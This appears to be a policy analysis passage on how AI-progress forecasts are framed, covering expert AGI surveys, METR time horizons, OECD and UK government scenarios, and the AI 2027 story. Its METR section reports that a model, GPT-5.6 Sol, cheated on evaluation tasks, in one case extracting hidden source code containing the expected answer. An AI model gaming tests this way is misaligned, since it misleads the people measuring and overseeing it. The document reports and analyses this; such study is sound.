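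Each year is a point forecast of when most of the survey's panellists would agree that a system meeting a strict definition exists, assuming they agree before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they would agree by then. To meet the definition, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

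On the same assumption, experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. If one expert held all these median views, her overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Her overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. A minister who hears only "experts expect AGI in 2050" will probably think there is an even chance of AGI by then. He also won't learn that the 25% and 75% dates are 26 years apart.

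Definitions can matter even more. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cite a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different framings of the same definition can also move estimates by 10 to 15 years. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

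### Intervals around a test result

The nonprofit research group METR publishes ranges for a narrower quantity, a model's **50% time horizon**. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it doesn't measure how long the model can run.

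METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart in May 2026, was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

These ranges show how precisely METR has measured an existing model, not how capable next year's models could be, so they are closer to the confidence intervals in the aid evaluations than to prediction intervals. METR wrote "at least" because its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 8.5 is better supported than the 55.

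In June 2026, METR (2026) gave three estimates for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that readers could easily mistake for a worst, middle and best case.

| What METR did with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

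All three estimates describe Sol in the same round of testing and differ only in how METR scored attempts in which it cheated. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in this way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimates are not separate scenarios, because scenarios describe different ways the world could turn out.

The choice of scoring rule still changes the estimate by a factor of up to about 24, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, that equals more than two and a half years of progress. METR considered none of the estimates robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

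### Scenarios that run from slow to fast

Government bodies have mostly preferred scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, uses the same four. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five.

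The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, using the method described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, from an "AI winter" to an "intelligence explosion".

| | Lowest case for 2030 | Highest case for 2030 | Who set the ends | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
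| OECD | Abilities close to those of 2025 | AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks | OECD staff, with expert interviews and review | None |
| Government Office for Science | AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Officials and outside experts | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI does specific, repetitive precision work in advanced factories, among other things | AI outperforms people in software engineering and makes major medical advances alone | The institute | Predicted shares of a panel vote |

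Forecasts differ in how much progress their lowest case assumes. Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence too weak to rule out a plateau. The Government Office for Science lists continued improvement in AI as a key finding, though it also says its scenarios are not predictions. Critics of the Forecasting Research Institute complained that even its slow case described something close to AGI. An official who plans for "slow progress" could therefore be planning for very different outcomes, depending on which document she uses.

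In 2023, British officials built AI scenarios from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and who would have access to it. They gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. The 2026 edition uses the same general method with a sixth uncertainty. Choosing scenarios for variety is a sensible way to broaden people's thinking, but it means that the number of scenarios in which something happens does not indicate how likely it is.

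The scenarios in these sets also run from slow to fast progress, rather than from bad to good like the pairs used in laboratory studies. In the British scenario Slow Burn, the economy gains little from AI, but security measures contain most harms. In Take-Off, growth is substantial, but systems that don't act as their makers intended pose severe risks. Readers could reasonably disagree about which is the worst case.

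The third of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth, has an economic boom, mostly secure systems and many new jobs. A reader who assumes the middle scenario is the real forecast will therefore expect one of the most pleasant futures in the set.

Readers could easily misinterpret the numbers attached to the Forecasting Research Institute's three cases. The institute asked its expert panel what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each case as the best match. Aigazine reported the answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the experts' odds of rapid progress by 2030. But a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid would answer 23%, although she sees no chance that rapid will win the vote. The share equals the probability only if the panel ends up unanimous. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report,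 according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### A story with dates

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives one detailed scenario instead of a set of bounds. It describes, almost month by month, how AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. The scenario has two endings, one in which the leading company races ahead and one in which it slows down. Because both branch from the same timeline, they give a range for what happens after the breakthrough but not for when it comes.

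The co-authors gave no probability for the story as a whole. They said that their own median dates for AGI were somewhat later than the story's, so it was never their central forecast. The year in the title makes that easy to forget, though readers also mistook RCP8.5 for a central forecast, and its name contains no year.

### Numbers and descriptions of risk

People who forecast AI catastrophe often give a single probability, called "P(doom)", that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. P(doom) provides a probability, which most scenarios lack, but omits how the catastrophe would happen, by when, and what governments would do in the meantime. Two people who both say 10% may be worried about different events and favour different policies.

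Take-Off describes severe risks from AI systems and a race in which companies neglect safety, but the Government Office for Science chose not to estimate how likely these outcomes are. It also left out any policy response by the UK government, so that departments could use the scenarios to test their own policies. The scenarios therefore assume that the government does not respond, much as the coal-heavy climate pathways assumed no climate policy. A reader who expects the government to act effectively but misses this assumption will overestimate the danger.

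Some risk projections are multiples of a starting risk. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Decision-makers can't use that range in a decision about cost without knowing the starting risk. A yearly risk of 0.1% would rise to 0.2–0.5%, while a yearly risk of 2% would rise to 4–10%.

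Forecasts can also combine descriptions with probabilities. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked panellists to spread their probability over levels of AI's impact by 2040, each with a historical comparison. On average, experts gave 35% to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like agriculture, and 11% to one like the rise of humans, which leaves about 30% for smaller effects. Readers can see what outcomes the experts have in mind and how likely they think each one is, though they don't get a full account of how any of them would come about. A government could probably ask its own experts the same question about its scenarios, provided it published their disagreement along with the average.

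### The record so far

Most AI forecasts are about years still to come, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration. The few early results show that forecasters can be wrong in different ways.

| Forecast | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues: software tasks of 4 hours at 50% success in mid-2030 if progress stalls | About 12 hours by February 2026 | A lower bound, though on a newer set of tasks |
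| Forecasting Research Institute: 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Forecasting Research Institute: a critical AI threshold for epidemic risk not reached until 2030 (most experts) | Reached in early 2025 | The majority's date, by about five years |
| *AI 2027*: measurable progress during 2025 | About 65% of the pace in the story | The story's pace, which was not a bound |

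The first row is the only clear case of a stated bound proving wrong. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026, the same month to which the Government Office for Science dates the 12-hour figure. A minister who treated "progress stalls" as the minimum to prepare for would already have been behind on this measure when the paper came out.

Two details weaken the result. METR has since changed its tasks, which may account for part of the increase. Hobbs and colleagues also set the bound lower than they needed to. They doubled a horizon of 137 minutes, but elsewhere in the same paper they give OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of 217 minutes, which would put the bound at 7.2 hours. The whole interval for Claude Mythos Preview is above 7.2 hours, but under METR's usual rule the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol starts at 5 hours.

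The task lengths do not define the scenario in which progress stalls. Hobbs and colleagues call them illustrative, and the scenario also includes poor memory, frequent errors and clumsy robots. Progress could still stall from here, but at a higher level than the paper's figure for software.

Progress has also been faster than the "continues" case projected. Starting from 137 minutes and doubling every seven months, the figure would take about 17 months to reach 12 hours. The best models reached 12 hours within a few months of the paper's cut-off. This doesn't mean the "accelerates" case has come true, because one fast stretch can't show that each doubling will be quicker than the last.

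The second row should be read differently, because a good median should prove too low about half the time. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. Before it closed on 11 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which doubled the record and passed the general public's median of 3 hours. Even if the record passes the experts' figure by December, one result above a median is not a sign of poor calibration.

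Several results that miss forecasts in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. In another exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute asked domain experts how accurate AI models would be on three benchmarks by June 2025. The experts gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more. The chance of all three outcomes happening would be about 2% if they were independent, but it is higher because a surprisingly good year for AI would raise all three scores together.

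By contrast, measurable progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Early in 2026, the scenario's authors put it at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though they found most of their qualitative predictions on schedule. If the rest of the story ran at 65% speed, its 32 months from April 2025 would take about 49, and it would end in mid-2029 instead of late 2027. That would still be well before the median expert's date.

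The team has also revised its forecasts. At the end of 2025 it adopted a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than the old one did. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. The authors said they were somewhat more confident because their modelling and evidence had improved. They seem to mean analytic confidence, that is, a sounder basis for the estimate, since the estimate itself had hardly changed.

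Other forecasts have moved much further. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues cite, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between one round and the next, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. None of those dates has arrived, so the revisions don't count as missed forecasts. But if a median can move by 13 years between surveys, there is good reason to treat the latest one as much less stable than it looks.

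### How readers respond

Experiments on AI forecasts have mostly tested single dates or general information. One of the most relevant is *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang (announced by UC Merced, 2025). In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted AI would be able to replace many kinds of workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group saw no date.

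According to ScienceBlog, people accepted that automation might come slightly sooner than they had thought, but their support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income barely changed. The most distant date, 2060, produced more worry about losing jobs. Readers may have found 2026 too soon to believe. If so, they could also disbelieve an extreme bound. For example, a government that publishes a very fast scenario to make officials less complacent might only persuade them to ignore it.

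According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, participants in the experiment estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, then rated their confidence in those estimates. Each group had about 610 people, enough to detect fairly small differences. But each treatment group saw only one date, so the experiment compares near dates with distant ones and can't show how upper and lower bounds affect confidence.

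Other studies suggest that averages will hide much of the effect. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The information reduced their concerns, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI and widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs. They also recorded whether people signed online petitions, which is useful because people can express alarm in a questionnaire without being willing to act on it.

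Specialists' beliefs may be even harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), people with training or work experience in machine learning rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after reading a short text. None of the texts shifted their beliefs significantly. However, a few pages of argument are a weak treatment for someone who has thought about the subject for years, and a detailed scenario might have more effect.

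None of these experiments compared a scenario pair with a point forecast of AI, or measured stated confidence, subjective uncertainty and trust in the forecaster together. Any claim about how AI scenarios affect readers' confidence therefore has to be based on the studies of sea levels, phone sales and infrastructure, and their results conflict.

It also isn't clear which of these findings is the best guide to AI scenarios. Climate scientists gained trust by giving a best and a worst case around a central estimate, but the OECD and British scenarios have no central estimate. The transport workshops used alternative futures much like the AI scenarios, and average confidence barely changed, but the experts were judging roads and ports they knew well. Most officials don't know AI that well, so they might respond more like Kuhn and Sniezek's students, who became surer of their forecasts after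 reading any scenario.

The evidence from governments is about whether scenarios are used, not what decision-makers believe. The Government Office for Science says that departments across the British government have used its earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, and that demand for them is steady. This account comes from the office that produced the scenarios, and it doesn't establish that any decision changed. For its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the office also commissioned research on how the public perceived the scenarios.

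Tabletop exercises, in which officials play assigned roles in an imagined crisis, would be a good way to test whether scenarios affect decision-makers' confidence. *AI 2027* drew on such games to help develop its story rather than to study their effect on players. An organiser could ask each official for a date, an 80% range and a confidence rating before and after the game. A control group would have to spend the same day discussing AI with only a point forecast.

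### The case for scenarios

Advocates of AI scenarios argue that forecasters lack the usual basis for assigning probabilities. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress. A median of such views may look precise only because it is reported without the spread.

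Past data are less helpful for forecasting AI than for forecasting batteries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers can't reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular capabilities, and that a high benchmark score may not translate into useful work. It estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, but says the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, efficiency would grow 16-fold at the low rate and almost 1,300-fold at the high one. The report warns policymakers against both underestimating new capabilities and overreacting to advances that have little practical effect, and concludes that they need to plan for several scenarios.

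In a similar recommendation from RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues want officials to prepare for AGI as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Officials would use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than plan around a predicted date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also think decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show whether their actions would change it.

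This is persuasive about which futures deserve a plan, but less so about how much to spend on each. A defence ministry with a limited budget does not prepare equally for every plausible war. When it gives one contingency ten times as much money as another, it is making a judgment about likelihood, even if nobody writes that judgment down.

METR's measurements suggest that evidence can reduce some of the deep uncertainty about AI progress, although the Government Office for Science says that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind. The measurements don't show what AI will be like in 2030, but within months they had exceeded the OECD's figure for stalled progress in software.

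### The case against, and some replies

One objection is that bounds can be arbitrary. In the OECD's fastest scenario, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Hobbs and colleagues describe that 10% as "relatively arbitrary" and show what happens with other values. Their dates fit a simple formula, with about 20 doublings from August 2025, the first taking seven months:

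months needed = 7 × (1 − r²⁰) / (1 − r)

Here r is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, so a 10% speed-up gives r = 0.9. With no speed-up, the total is 7 × 20 = 140 months.

| Speed-up per doubling | Months needed | Year in the OECD paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 2037 |
| 3% | 106 | 2034 |
| 10% | 61 | 2030 |
| 30% | 23 | 2027 |

A small change in an assumption that nobody can measure moves the date by years. Hobbs and colleagues published the alternatives in an annex, but the summary of the four scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves out the calculation. Readers of the summary learn that human-level AI by 2030 is "plausible" but cannot see how much that depends on the choice of 10%.

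The units can mislead too. In the middle scenario, where progress continues, AI systems in mid-2030 succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person 24 days. These are 24-hour days, because the paper defines a month as 43,830 minutes. A person working eight hours a day would need 72 working days, or more than three months. An official who read "24 days" as about five working weeks would underestimate the length of these tasks by a factor of three.

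Critics can also point out that a vivid story makes its events seem likelier than they are, and *AI 2027* is about as vivid as forecasts get. A good answer is that detail makes a story checkable. The forecasters could grade their predicted pace after a year because they had given specific figures. Nobody can do that for Slow Burn, in which "AI progress slows" and adoption is "limited". The danger remains, however, because most people who remember the story will never read the grading.

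Here too, readers may adopt a middle case as the forecast. The OECD has an even number of scenarios, so none is exactly in the middle, but "progress continues" sounds like what happens if nothing unusual occurs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on demanding futures they are unprepared for, and not to settle on the comfortable one. It is unclear whether planners can follow that advice. Climate modellers have given similar warnings for years without much success.

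Short summaries also distort probability forecasts, so leaving out scenarios does not solve the problem. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that a Forecasting Research Institute blog post on when AI would beat superforecasters lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the AGI survey shows how easily nuance can be lost, since "2050" is much easier to repeat than the conditions attached to it.

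Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also suggest using scenarios without choosing among them, by agreeing in advance on what evidence would make officials reconsider. One of their examples is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Suppose a government sets the trigger at a 50% time horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, and assumes the horizon doubles every seven months. Starting from 16 hours, AI would reach the trigger in about 16 months. Using the ends of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, it would take about 23 months from 8.5 hours and less than 4 months from 55 hours.

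The government has to be ready for the earliest of these, but it doesn't have to decide which is right. It also has to decide beforehand how to count cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol is far below 80 hours by METR's usual rule, but it passed that mark in June 2026 if cheating counts as success.
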